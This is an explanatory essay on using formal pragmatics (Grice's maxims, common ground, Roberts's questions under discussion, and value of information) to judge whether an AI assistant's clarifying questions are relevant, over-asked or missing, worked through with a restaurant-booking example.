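# Judging the relevance of an AI's clarifying questions with formal pragmatics

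## What has to be judged, and the concepts needed

A clarifying question is one an AI assistant asks a user so that it can better carry out the user's request. People leave things out when they ask for help. For example, someone who types "Book a table for my team this Friday" has not said how many people are coming, so the assistant can either guess the number or ask first. Formal pragmatics is the part of linguistics and philosophy that uses logic and probability to describe how context shapes what people mean. It includes fairly exact accounts of what makes one remark relevant to another, which might help someone grading an assistant's questions.

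Assistants sometimes guess when they should ask, and sometimes ask when they should guess. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that they tend to answer immediately and fill gaps with assumptions. Prompting them to ask does not solve this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that the models they prompted either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail.

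### Four verdicts

The evaluator usually works from a transcript in which the assistant asks the user something, and has to judge whether the assistant should have asked. Identifying the question is easier than judging it, but still requires rules. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents working from incomplete instructions, counts any explicit request to the user for information, constraints or permission that the task needs. It excludes rhetorical questions, doubts that stay in the agent's private reasoning, and optional follow-ups unrelated to the task. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behavior of research agents into three categories: the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing that anything is missing.

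Labels like these record that the agent asked a question, but little about whether it was the right one. One estimate in *AM-Bench* replaces the result of a run that contains a question with the average result of runs on the complete instructions. This assumes that, whatever the agent asked, the answer would have supplied all the missing information.

An evaluator needs to keep four verdicts apart:

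- *Irrelevant*: no answer to the question would bear on the question under discussion, which is the question, stated or implied, that the people in the conversation are currently trying to answer.
- *Over-asked*: the question may well be relevant, but at the moment of asking it costs more than its answer is worth to the assistant's choice of what to do.
- *Well asked*: the question is relevant and its answer is worth more than the asking.
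- *Needed but not asked* (under-asking): the assistant acts without putting a question that would have been worth its cost.

Irrelevant questions and over-asking both involve questions the assistant should not have asked, but they need different fixes. Irrelevant questions suggest that the assistant misread the request. An assistant that over-asks may have understood the request but misjudged the stakes or the user's patience. Under-asking is hard to grade because the transcript doesn't contain the missing question, so the evaluator has to work out what the assistant could have asked.

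People seem to separate relevant from irrelevant questions without training. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave about 120 participants short scenes, such as a friend in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets who says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Participants rated how likely they were to respond in various ways. They rated "Why should I do that?", along with doing nothing and merely saying "OK", about 43 points out of 100 below clarifying or acting. "Why should I do that?" is also rude, which may explain part of its low rating. Moving from no uncertainty to a little raised the ratings of clarifying questions by about 23 points more than those of "Why should I do that?" This is better evidence about relevance, because the question is equally rude in both cases.

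Agents over-ask when they have a quota to fill. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn plain-language questions into database queries, and instructed them to ask a set number of clarifying questions first. With a quota of two, most questions addressed ambiguities that annotators had marked. With a quota of ten, the agent asked on average 4.8 questions that addressed a marked ambiguity, 2.9 about matters that were not critical and 1.8 that the user could not answer. Forcing the agent to keep asking also recovered substantial performance, so it had been under-asking before. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two other benchmarks that found under-asking. In one, ten language models showed a bias against asking, which grew worse as the dialogue went on. In the other, agents tended to invent the missing details of a software command when they could have asked for them.

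The number of questions an AI asks is not enough to distinguish these verdicts. *CLEAT* (2026) compared several methods on how often they asked when instructions were incomplete and how accurately they judged whether clarification was needed. Methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in accuracy. In a household planning test, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The assistant also keeps a running estimate of what the user wants, so its better results can't be attributed entirely to asking less, but they show that a high question count is not a sign of quality.

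### Why word overlap fails

An easy way to score a question automatically is to count the words it shares with a reference question written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of text similarity, do this with single words and short runs of words. Researchers still use them. For example, *Ask Good Questions for Large Language Models* (2025) used them, along with other tests, to compare generated questions with questions from human experts.

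Suppose an assistant is booking a table and the reference question is "How many people are coming?" The question "How many people are engineers?" shares four of the reference's five words but doesn't help with the booking, while "Is it for six or ten?" shares none and would get the assistant the number it needs. *STRIVE* (2025) criticizes these measures more generally for ignoring rephrasing and whether a question suits its context or has an answer there. In their survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2023), Zamani, Trippas and colleagues call text matching unreliable for generated clarifying questions and add that such scores correlate poorly with user satisfaction in conversational systems.

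*Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) measured the overlap between two reference answers to the same question about a story. On ROUGE-1, which compares single words and runs from 0 to 1, the two references scored 0.28, while a system's answers scored 0.26 against the references. On ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, the scores were 0.06 and 0.05. If two good answers differ from each other as much as a system's answer differs from them, the score doesn't measure quality. Overlap scores should work no better for clarifying questions, which are short and easy to reword.

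Comparing meanings instead of words solves part of the problem. *CLAIM* (2026) measures how close a generated question is in meaning to the reference, and has a language model judge whether the two ask about the same kind of missing detail. But a request with two gaps has at least two good questions, so an assistant scored against a single reference loses marks if it picks the other one. Zamani and colleagues describe the same problem in recorded dialogues, where an evaluator who treats the recorded turn as the correct one will fail a capable system for doing the task differently.

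A better approach is to judge a question by the information it retrieves. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, took trivia problems that need several facts, deleted one fact, and let a model ask for it. For example, they removed the sentence giving Terry Riley's birth date from a problem about when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. Any wording that retrieves the sentence earns the same credit. However, their test has no penalty for asking and does not examine whether the model should have asked at all, so it cannot show that a question was unnecessary.

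Evaluators can also have a judge rate relevance directly, without a reference. Under the rubric in *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026), the judge rates whether each question was "directly relevant to resolving the identified ambiguities" and aimed at the actual source of confusion. This is sensible but incomplete, because it explains relevance with the word "relevant" and leaves the judge to decide what that means.

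### Grice's maxims and common ground

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice made the classic attempt to say what makes a remark appropriate. He proposed that people in conversation normally cooperate, and that each expects the other's contribution to suit the accepted purpose of the exchange at that stage. He broke this down into maxims, and two groups of them matter here. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant."

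Grice compared conversation with practical help. If someone mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, rather than two or six. If someone is mixing a cake, the helper should not hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later. Grice's quantity maxims concern the information a speaker gives. Applied to questions, they would mean that an assistant should ask for as much detail as the job requires and no more. Like the oven cloth, a question can also be out of place at one stage of a task and useful at a later one.

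Grice's maxims lack detail as a marking scheme. Grice suspected that the maxim of relevance might already cover the rule against saying too much, so an evaluator who scores the two separately may count one fault twice. He also admitted that "Be relevant" hides problems he found "exceedingly difficult": what kinds of relevance there are, how relevance shifts during a conversation, and how people can legitimately change the subject. One response is relevance theory, a later account that weighs what a hearer gains from a remark against the effort of understanding it. Another starts from what the speakers already share.

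Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) describes that shared background as what the participants take for granted and take each other to take for granted. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the plan to be common ground, each must not only count on it but also assume that the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* distinguishes views that treat common ground as a set of propositions, a structure of mental states, or a structure of norms. The first is the simplest to calculate with, and it suits an assistant whose inner states are hard to inspect.

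Speakers can add information to the common ground without stating it. Stalnaker observes that when Alice says "I have to pick up my sister at the airport", her hearers normally just add that she has a sister. Likewise, a user who writes "my team" takes it for granted that there is a team and expects the assistant to accept this. The assistant may still not know *which* team the user means. A record of earlier bookings could tell it, but an assistant meeting the user for the first time has no such record.

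### Questions as sets of possible answers

To turn "bears on" into something an evaluator can check, we can start with the possible situations of formal pragmatics, which are complete ways things might be. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. For example, "Six people are coming" is the set of all situations in which six people come, whatever the weather or the menu. The situations compatible with the common ground form what Stalnaker called the context set. When someone makes a statement and the others accept it, they remove the situations in which it is false from this set.

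A question sorts the possible situations into groups that do not overlap, one for each complete answer, an idea Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984). *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts 2012) illustrates it with "Who did Mary invite?" If Alice and Grace are the only candidates, there are four groups of situations, in which Mary invited both, only Alice, only Grace, or nobody. A *complete answer* picks out one group, and a *partial answer* rules out at least one. The partial answer "Mary didn't invite Grace" rules out two of the four and leaves open whether she invited Alice.

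Roberts's formal definition of a partial answer is slightly stricter than this, because it requires the answer to settle, for at least one person, whether Mary invited her. "If Mary invited Alice, she invited Grace too" rules out the possibility that Mary invited only Alice, but it doesn't settle whether she invited Alice or whether she invited Grace. It therefore fails Roberts's test but passes the looser one, which van Rooij also uses in *Comparing Questions and Answers*. The looser test suits an evaluator better because users often reply with hints and conditions that narrow the possibilities without settling any single point.

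Whether a reply answers a question depends on what the asker already knows. Van Rooij's example is the question of which languages are official in Belgium. "The official languages of its major neighboring countries" settles it for someone who knows the neighbors and their languages, and is useless to anyone else. Similarly, "same as last time" completely answers a question about party size if the assistant has the last booking on file. Whether there is anything to ask also depends on what the asker knows, since no question remains once that knowledge leaves only one group of situations.

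The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes known weaknesses in this way of modeling questions. When the question is "If Friday is full, would Saturday do?", the reply "Friday isn't full" makes it moot without answering it as intended, and a simple division into groups cannot represent the difference. "Six people or ten?" raises a similar problem when the reply is "Neither, eight." Inquisitive semantics, a newer framework, allows answers to overlap and counts anything that resolves the issue as an answer. The older model is enough when the possible answers are few and fixed in advance.

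A larger gap is that the division treats all distinctions alike. If one question is better than another whenever its answer would also answer the other, then asking for every guest's name, age and diet is better than asking how many guests there are. Van Rooij addresses this by treating questions as tools for making decisions.

A *decision problem* consists of the actions open to someone, the facts they are unsure of, the probability of each possibility, and the utility of each action in each case. The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility, weighted by those probabilities: EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summing over the possible states s. Tsvilodub and colleagues use the example of a bartender whose customer asks "What drinks do you have?" and might want either cocktails or soft drinks. Listing the right kind has a utility of 1, listing the wrong kind has 0, and reciting the whole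 menu has 1 minus a penalty for the effort. Suppose the customer is equally likely to want either kind and the penalty is 0.3. Listing only the cocktails then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and reciting the whole menu has 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so a bartender who must answer at once does better to recite the menu.

### The restaurant example

The request "Book a table for my team this Friday" is an example simple enough to work through by hand. The user's *domain goal* is to have a suitable table on the right evening. Roberts uses this term for something a person wants to achieve in the world apart from learning something. The assistant can book immediately or first ask one of five questions. The probabilities are assumed for the example.

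| Question | What the assistant has to go on |
|---|---|
| (a) "Is that six people or ten?" | Six and ten are equally likely |
| (b) "Do you mean this coming Friday or the one after?" | 95% this coming Friday, 5% the one after |
| (c) "Would you like a window table or a booth?" | The two are equally likely, but the restaurant assigns seats itself |
| (d) "Which team do you mean?" | No fixed probability; it depends on the common ground |
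| (e) "How long has the team worked together?" | No information |

A correct booking is worth 1. If the assistant books for ten and six people come, the booking is worth 0.8, since everyone can sit down but a few chairs stay empty. If it books for six and ten come, the booking is worth 0. A booking for the wrong date is also worth 0, or −3 if the user loses a deposit. Anyone judging one of the five questions can treat the details outside that question as settled.

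## Stating what the user's request leaves open

The relevance of a clarifying question depends on the question under discussion, which the evaluator therefore has to write down first. This step is easy to skip. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, for example, the judge that sorts the agents' behavior receives only the user's query and the agent's response. Without a statement of what was missing from the query, a judge could credit an agent for noticing a gap that didn't matter.

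### Roberts's stack of questions

In an influential account of questions under discussion, written in 1996 and published in a journal in 2012, Roberts treats conversation as a joint inquiry into how things are. She calls "What is the way things are?" the Big Question. Nobody can tackle it directly, so speakers break it into smaller questions. If the others accept a question, everyone is committed to answering it, and speakers choose among the possible answers by making assertions.

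Accepted questions form a stack. A new question goes on top, and the top one is the current question under discussion. It comes off when the common ground settles the answer, or when the speakers find that they can't practically answer it. Suppose an assistant asks how many people are coming and the user replies that nobody will know until Friday. That reply takes the question off the stack, and an assistant that asks again is pursuing a question the user has given up on.

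Speakers can't put just any question on top. A complete answer to the new question must give at least a partial answer to each question beneath it. Roberts illustrates this with a tiny world that contains two people, Hilary and Robin, and two foods, bagels and tofu:

- Who ate what?
  - What did Hilary eat?
    - Did Hilary eat bagels?
    - Did Hilary eat tofu?
  - What did Robin eat?
    - Did Robin eat bagels?
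    - Did Robin eat tofu?

Once someone has asked whether Hilary ate bagels, the stack holds "Who ate what?", "What did Hilary eat?" and, on top, "Did Hilary eat bagels?" A "yes" removes the top question. When the speakers also know whether she ate tofu, they know everything Hilary ate, so "What did Hilary eat?" is removed too and they turn to Robin. After the last answer about Robin, the stack is empty. Roberts calls a plan like this a strategy of inquiry, meaning a question and the smaller inquiries that serve to answer it.

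The links between questions are looser in real conversation. Suppose someone asks "What kinds of seafood will John eat?" and then "Isn't John allergic to clams?" If he is, everyone can infer that he won't eat clams, but if he isn't, he might still avoid them because he keeps kosher. Roberts argues that the allergy question is still relevant because asking it assumes the bridging question "What reasons would John have for not eating clams?" If someone then mentions that John does keep kosher, the speakers can leave the allergy question unanswered, since it mattered only for answering the larger question.

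"Which team do you mean?" can work in the same way for the restaurant booking. If the assistant knows how many people are in each of the user's teams, it can get the number of diners from the answer, even though the restaurant doesn't need to know which team is coming.

### From an instruction to a question

Users often give an assistant instructions. The 1996 paper sets imperatives aside, but it does give a role to domain goals, the things people are trying to achieve. People tend to ask first about whatever concerns these goals, so the goals determine which of the many smaller questions they take up. Roberts (2018), in *Speech Acts in Discourse Context*, requires rational speakers to pursue questions that serve the domain goals they already have.

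In *Information Structure*, an afterword to the original paper, Roberts (2012) adds each speaker's goals to the record of the conversation. An accepted question gives all the speakers the shared goal of answering it, and an accepted instruction gives its recipient a goal. In her example, a nurse tells a patient not to eat on the morning before a test, and the patient asks, "May I drink water?" The nurse hasn't asked a question that this could help answer. Roberts suggests that the patient's question is relevant to the goal the nurse proposed, because it asks what that goal is and so helps the patient achieve it. She offers this as an idea worth exploring and doesn't work it out in detail.

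Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, gives a more exact account of what an instruction means, using *realization conditions* in place of the truth conditions that statements have. These conditions specify what would have to become true of the world for the instruction to count as carried out. To find which of them are still unknown, an evaluator can ask, "What would count as doing this?" The patient, for instance, doesn't know whether drinking a glass of water in the morning would count as following the nurse's instruction.

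The goals in this account are conditional. A teacher who tells you to finish your homework doesn't expect you to harm yourself to do it. Likewise, someone who asks for a table on Friday presumably wants one only if the restaurant is open and has space. If it turns out to be full, that raises a question that wasn't open when the user made the request, such as "Would Saturday do?"

People can also drop a goal when they have met the larger goal behind it in some other way. Roberts imagines a mother who tells her child to visit Aunt Agatha in Nebraska so that Agatha has company. If the child brings Agatha to Chicago instead, the child no longer needs to go to Nebraska or to ask how to get there. An evaluator therefore has to identify the goal the user had when the assistant asked its question, which may differ from the goal at the start of the conversation.

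Instructions can also leave open how to do something. In *Modeling the clarification potential of instructions*, Benotti and Blackburn (2017) discuss an exchange in which Ann says "Turn it on" and Bill replies "By pushing the red button?" They propose that many questions come from an instruction's unstated steps. Their method uses planning software to work out which actions the instruction requires in the current situation. The follower may ask about any step they can't take for granted.

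A first check covered one dialogue from a collection in which one person guides another through a virtual world. Clarifications made up 27% of the follower's turns, and 65% of these were about how to carry out the instruction, rather than hearing it, understanding its words or identifying the objects. Besides coming from a single dialogue, these figures reflect a follower who had neither a map nor a list of the tasks, which makes such questions more likely. But the method is useful to an evaluator because it finds gaps by looking at what the action needs.

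### Reconstructing an unstated question

People seldom state the question they are trying to answer. According to Roberts, hearers work it out by *accommodation*. If a speaker clearly takes a question for granted and nobody objects, everyone carries on as if it had already been under discussion. Hearers accommodate unstated facts in the same way, as when a speaker mentions Alice's sister and they accept that Alice has one.

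In spoken English, stress helps hearers work out which question a sentence answers. "Mary invited NOBODY" is a natural answer to "Who did Mary invite?", but "MARY invited nobody" is not. A user who said "Book a table for my TEAM" aloud might be correcting an assistant that had booked for the family. Typed requests rarely show stress, so an evaluator has to rely on the wording, the user's apparent goal and the earlier conversation.

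The reason a user left something out also matters. Roberts argues that a cooperative speaker must have reason to expect that the hearer can work out what they mean. A user who doesn't say how many people are coming may believe that the assistant already knows the team. The user may also be happy to let the assistant decide some things, such as which table they get, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about them. Users also forget things, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that every omission was deliberate.

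### A procedure for writing the question down

The evaluator can reconstruct the question in four steps:

1. Write down the domain goal as a result the user wants in the world.
2. List the open parameters, which are the details someone would have to fix to bring that result about.
3. Cross out each parameter that the context has settled, and note what settled it.
4. Turn whatever remains into one question, with a subquestion for each remaining parameter.

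The second step takes the most work. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) sorts underspecified queries into three types, which provide a checklist for this step. Some queries lack an expected component, such as the number of people in a request for a restaurant table. Others contain a word or reference that could refer to several things, such as "my team". In the third type, the general meaning is clear but the specifics depend on a perspective or level of detail. "Richest", for instance, could refer to a club's income or its owner's wealth.

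An evaluator who looks only for unclear words will miss some of what a request leaves open. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models on a building task and found no strong correlation between ambiguity in the language and the clarification questions people asked. In one exchange, the instructor gave the color and quantity but not the orientation, and the builder asked "how should they be oriented". The builder would have needed to know this even if every word had been clear. For many tasks, an evaluator can get a list of parameters from the tool the assistant uses. For example, a restaurant's booking form shows what a booking requires.

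For the restaurant request, the domain goal is a suitable table on the right evening, and the next two steps give this table:

| Parameter | What the context provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, time, name | All three, by assumption | Nothing |
| Date | "This Friday" | A 5% chance that the user means the Friday after |
| Number of people | "My team" | Six or ten, unless the assistant knows the team |
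| Type of table | The restaurant assigns seats itself | Nothing that the assistant can choose |

The remaining question is "For how many people, and on which Friday, should the assistant book?" If the user's records show a single team with six members, the number is known and only the date remains open.

The date shows how strict the third step should be. If the evaluator crosses the date out because it is 95% certain, as many people would, a question about it will look irrelevant. The issue is whether a 5% risk justifies the interruption, which depends on how bad a mistake would be and is a separate judgment. At this stage, it is safer to keep any possibility that a reasonable hearer would consider and leave out only the far-fetched ones.

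### How broad the question should be

Evaluators probably go wrong most often by stating the question too broadly or too narrowly. If an evaluator writes "What does the user want?", then "Would you like a window table or a booth?" counts as relevant, because the reply reveals something the user wants, even though the assistant can't act on it. "Do you like jazz?" would count too. The broadest question is the Big Question, which every informative question helps to answer, so a relevance test based on it would reject none of them.

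Suppose the evaluator writes only "How many people are coming?" Asking which Friday the user means would count as irrelevant, because neither Friday rules out six or ten people. The evaluator would penalize the assistant for checking a date that, if wrong, could cost the user a deposit.

These two errors follow from how questions relate to each other. In Roberts's terms, one question entails another if every complete answer to the first also completely answers the second. "What do you like?" entails "What food do you like?" Any reply that rules out an answer to the narrower question also rules out answers to the broader one. So moving to a broader question in this sense can make more clarifying questions count as relevant, but it never makes a relevant one irrelevant.

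A sensible level is the one at which the user handed over the task. This level isn't always obvious, because goals serve further goals. The table is for a dinner, and the dinner may be meant to cheer up the team. But the user asked only for a booking, so "What booking should the assistant make?" is about right. If the user had written "Organize a nice evening for my team", the food, the seating and the music would be open too.

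Bridging questions can also make the question too broad. An evaluator could defend "How long has the team worked together?" by supposing that the dinner might celebrate an anniversary, which might call for a private room. An evaluator with enough imagination could connect anything to a restaurant booking this way. In the clam example, the assumption that made the connection (people don't eat what they are allergic to) was already part of the common ground. Evaluators can apply the same condition and reject a bridge that depends on something nobody in the conversation has taken for granted.

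It also helps to write the question before reading what the assistant asked, because the evaluator may otherwise be tempted to adjust it to fit. The evaluator can then test it on a couple of easy cases. For the booking, "How many people are coming?" should count as relevant, and "How long has the team worked together?" should not.

### When a request has several readings

Even a careful evaluator may end up with more than one candidate. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, studied this problem on a Reddit forum where people can ask about anything. They collected exchanges consisting of a question, an answer and the asker's reply, because the reply often reveals what the asker meant. In one, someone asked why the TI-84 calculator was still "so huge" after 20 years when a phone could do much more. The answerer took "huge" to mean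 popular and explained why teachers require it, but the asker had meant bulky. Another person asked whether chiropractors are considered doctors, wanting to know whether they can prescribe medicine, and got an answer about training and titles.

The researchers had seven linguists annotate 500 exchanges. They chose 400 in which the asker seemed dissatisfied and 100 in which the asker seemed satisfied, so the sample can't show how often people misread each other. Some of the linguists wrote down the question the answerer had apparently answered. Others used the asker's reply to rewrite the original question more clearly.

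Next, two language models listed possible readings of each question. Outside annotators judged 76% of a sample of these readings reasonable. Students also wrote their own readings for 30 questions, and the models' lists contained 78% of them on average. Another model then identified which readings each answer in the Reddit thread addressed, and the researchers gave more weight to answers with more upvotes.

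They used *entropy*, H = −Σ p × log₂ p, to measure how much the answerers disagreed, where p is the share of answers that take each reading. Entropy is 0 if every answer takes the same reading and 2 bits if the answers are spread evenly over four readings. High entropy marks a poorly posed question, where people can't identify a dominant reading even after thinking about what the asker meant. To check the measure, they had two people who hadn't seen the threads rate how likely each reading was. These ratings were also more spread out for the 50 questions with the highest entropy than for the 50 with the lowest.

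Srikanth and colleagues then gave the questions to 12 language models from 2024, limiting each answer to five sentences. Like people's answers, the models' answers were spread over many readings when a question was poorly posed. But a single model answer covered 77% of the listed readings on average, against 44% for a single human answer. This gap may be partly an artifact, since language models also wrote the list of readings. Newer models may behave differently.

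When people did agree on a reading, the models often chose a different one or still covered several. For example, people took "Why can't I get drunk?" to be about how the asker was drinking, while the models' responses covered the legal drinking age and medications. When the user only wants information, covering several readings is a reasonable substitute for asking which one they meant. It works less well when the user wants the assistant to act. An assistant can explain two senses of "huge" in one reply, but it shouldn't book one table for six and another for ten.

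The study also gives evaluators a reason not to keep only the most popular reading of a question, since that reading is sometimes not what the asker meant. Among askers who replied to an answer that took a less popular reading, those with poorly posed questions were 11% more likely to be satisfied than those with clear ones. When the linguists rewrote questions using the asker's reply, the new versions were further in meaning from the most popular reading than the originals.

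A better approach is to keep every plausible candidate, give each a rough weight, and judge the assistant's question against all of them. Often the verdict is the same for every candidate. "Is that six people or ten?" is relevant whether the user handed over only the booking or the whole evening. Asking about a window table or a booth is relevant only if the user handed over the whole evening. If the evaluator gives that reading a weight of 0.2, they can record the question as relevant with probability 0.2 instead of choosing yes or no. The weights could come from several people who independently write down the question the user's request leaves open, provided they agree well enough.

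Some clarifying questions, such as "Do you mean bulky or popular?", ask which reading of the request is right. An evaluator should count these as relevant while both readings are still plausible, because the reply tells the assistant which question to work on.

The evaluator should weigh the candidates using only what came before the assistant's question. The TI-84 owner's reply makes clear that "huge" meant bulky, but the person who answered hadn't seen that reply. An evaluator who reads the whole transcript first can easily conclude that the request was clear all along and mark a reasonable question as unnecessary.

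## Sorting the question by what it asks about

A clarifying question can be about what the user meant by a word ("Do you mean bulky or popular?") or about a fact that even a perfect understanding of the request wouldn't supply ("How many people are coming?"). An evaluator needs to tell these apart, because a question about the user's words can be reasonable even if its answer doesn't help settle the question under discussion.

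### Levels of understanding

In research on dialogue, a *clarification request* is a question about the form or meaning of something just said. The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Jens Allwood independently described four levels at which a listener can fail to understand a speaker:

| Level | What the listener has to do | Question after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Notice that someone is talking to them | "Are you talking to me?" |
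| Hearing | Make out the words | "What did you say?" |
| Meaning | Work out what the words mean and refer to | "Which Peter?" |
| Intended action | Recognize what the speaker wants done and take it up | "Do I take the stairs up or down?" |

The levels build on each other. In *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) give the example of Anna telling Barny to sit down. If he sits, she knows he noticed, heard and understood her. If she says it in Spanish and he just repeats "siéntate", she knows he heard the word, but he may not know any Spanish. A question can give the same kind of evidence. "Which team do you mean?" shows that the assistant has read the request and found one phrase it can't resolve, while "What do you mean?" shows very little.

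An assistant that reads typed text should rarely have trouble with attention or hearing, so an evaluator mostly needs finer distinctions within the other two levels. Schlangen, in *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue* (2004), classifies clarification requests by the problem that caused them:

- *An unknown word*: "What does 'kowtow' mean?"
- *Sentence structure*: after "I saw a man with a telescope", the listener asks who had the telescope.
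- *Reference*: "Which Peter?"
- *Other ambiguity*: after "Every wire has to be connected to a power source", the listener asks whether all the wires can share one.
- *The connection between statements*: a witness says "Max fell. John pushed him", and the judge asks whether Max fell because of the push.
- *Intention*: someone suggests meeting next week, hears "My parents in law are visiting on Tuesday", and asks whether that makes Tuesday good or bad.

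Schlangen made up many of these examples to show that each problem can occur, so the list can't be used to estimate how common the problems are. But it works well as a checklist. In the restaurant request, "this Friday" and "my team" both raise problems of reference.

Information from one level can also resolve a doubt at another. Schlangen imagines a British travel system that can't tell whether a caller wants a train to Brighton or Boston. No train runs from Britain to Boston, so the system can choose Brighton without asking. An evaluator should check whether the rest of the request already clarifies an unclear word.

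### Why "Paul?" is a sensible reply

Suppose Ann asks "Is Paul coming?" and Ben replies "Paul?" Even a complete answer to Ben's question, such as "Paul Miller, from accounts", leaves open whether Paul is coming. Roberts's rule for adding questions to the stack therefore excludes Ben's question, even though it is a natural reply.

Jonathan Ginzburg and his colleagues developed an account of dialogue that explains this. Łupkowski and Ginzburg (2016), in *Query responses*, describe its main parts. Each speaker keeps a separate record of the conversation, which contains the facts they take to be shared, the questions under discussion, and any utterances they are still working out. Applied to Ann and Ben, the account goes like this:

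1. Ann asks her question and adds it to her own record as the question under discussion.
2. Ben can't tell who "Paul" refers to, so he sets her utterance aside. He keeps its sound and grammar as well as whatever he has understood, because clarification requests often echo the original wording.
3. The unresolved name makes questions about the utterance available, such as "Who do you mean by 'Paul'?" Ben puts this one at the top of his own questions under discussion.
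4. He says only "Paul?", and the question he has in mind supplies the rest of the meaning.
5. Ann tells him which Paul she means. Ben finishes interpreting her utterance, adds her original question to his record, and can now answer it.

Until the last step, Ann and Ben have different questions under discussion. This suggests a way to reconcile the account with Roberts's. Her rule restricts what people can ask once they have accepted an earlier question, and Ben can't accept a question he hasn't understood. His reply opens a short inquiry into the conversation itself, and that inquiry has to finish before the original one can start.

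The same thing happens when someone asks an assistant "When does the library close?" and it replies "Which library?" The user's answer gives no information about closing times, so an evaluator who only checked whether it narrowed down the closing time would mark a necessary question as irrelevant. For clarification requests, the evaluator should instead check whether the user's words had more than one plausible interpretation.

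*On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, 2001) distinguishes four readings of "Paul?" Ben might be checking what Ann is asking ("Are you asking whether *Paul* is coming?"), what the name refers to ("Who is Paul?"), which word she said ("Did you say 'Paul'?"), or whether she made a mistake ("Did you mean to say 'Paula'?").

Schlangen objects that these readings don't identify what went wrong. If someone asks "Did Bo leave?" and the listener says "Who?", the reading "For which person are you asking whether they left?" fits both a listener who missed the name and one who heard it but doesn't know which Bo it is. An assistant's developers would want to distinguish these cases, because mishearing a name and failing to look it up need different fixes. For evaluation, Schlangen's causes are more useful than the four readings.

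Even the cause can be hard to determine. In one recorded conversation, George mentions "a piece of spunyarn" and his listener asks "Spunyarn?" George says "Spunyarn, yes", and the listener asks "What's spunyarn?" Purver and colleagues concluded that George had misunderstood the first question, which was also about the meaning. Rodríguez and Schlangen (2004), in *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues*, think it equally likely that the listener first checked the word and then asked what it meant. They recorded such cases as ambiguous, and evaluators could do the same. Evaluators could also use the later conversation to work out what a question was about, as long as they don't use it to decide whether there was a reason to ask.

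### What people ask about in practice

Purver and colleagues searched about 150,000 words of English dialogue in the British National Corpus, taking 200 turns from each of 59 transcripts. Clarification requests made up just under 3% of sentences overall and just under 4% in everyday conversation.

About 31% of the requests were stock phrases such as "Pardon?" and 29% repeated a fragment of what the other person had said, as in "Two people?" Explicit questions such as "What do you mean?" accounted for 14%, and single question words such as "Who?" for 13%. Across the four readings, 47% of requests checked what the speaker was asking or asserting, 35% checked the words, 15% asked what an expression meant or referred to, and 2% suggested a correction. A single expert did all the labeling, which matters because some of these readings are debatable.

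People working on a task behave somewhat differently. Rodríguez and Schlangen studied 22 German dialogues in which one person told another how to build a model plane. They found 230 clarification requests in 3,962 turns, or 5.8%. Rieser and Moore (2005), in *Implications for Generating Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues*, found 98 in 2,098 turns of telephone conversation between customers and a travel agent, or 4.6%. They also compared the three collections:

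| | Everyday conversation | Building a plane | Booking travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification requests | 418 | 230 | 98 |
| Follow directly after the unclear utterance | 84% | 95% | 93% |
| Ask the speaker to confirm a guess | 47% | 62% | 73% |
| Ask the speaker to repeat or elaborate | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Get no response | 17% | 9% | 6% |

Rieser and Moore conclude that people working on a task are more cautious but try to be efficient. They usually form a guess and check it. For example, when a customer says "I'll be returning on Thursday the fifth", the agent asks "The fifth of February?" and the customer only has to say yes. The collections differ in other ways too. Some of the everyday conversations involved several people, and poor recordings may have hidden some of the responses.

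The causes depended heavily on the setting. Among the plane builders, 52% of the requests were about what something referred to, often a pointing word such as "there". Another 22% were about the speaker's intentions and 12% about hearing. On the telephone, reference caused 40% of the requests, hearing 31% and intentions 8%. Labeling the cause was moderately reliable, with two annotators of the German dialogues reaching a kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

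### Questions the task depends on

None of these studies covered questions like "How many people are coming?", asked when a request is clear but incomplete. Łupkowski and Ginzburg came closer by collecting questions that people answered with another question. In one example, someone asks "Who murdered Smith?" and the reply is "Who was in town?" They call this reply a *dependent question* because the answer to the first question depends on the answer to the second.

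The formal definition says that one question depends on another if anything that resolves the second also gives some information about the first. Łupkowski and Ginzburg illustrate how this works in a conversation:

- Someone asks who they should invite for tomorrow.
- The other person replies, "Who will agree to come?"
- The first speaker names three people, and perhaps a fourth.
- The other person can now answer the original question, and suggests one of them.

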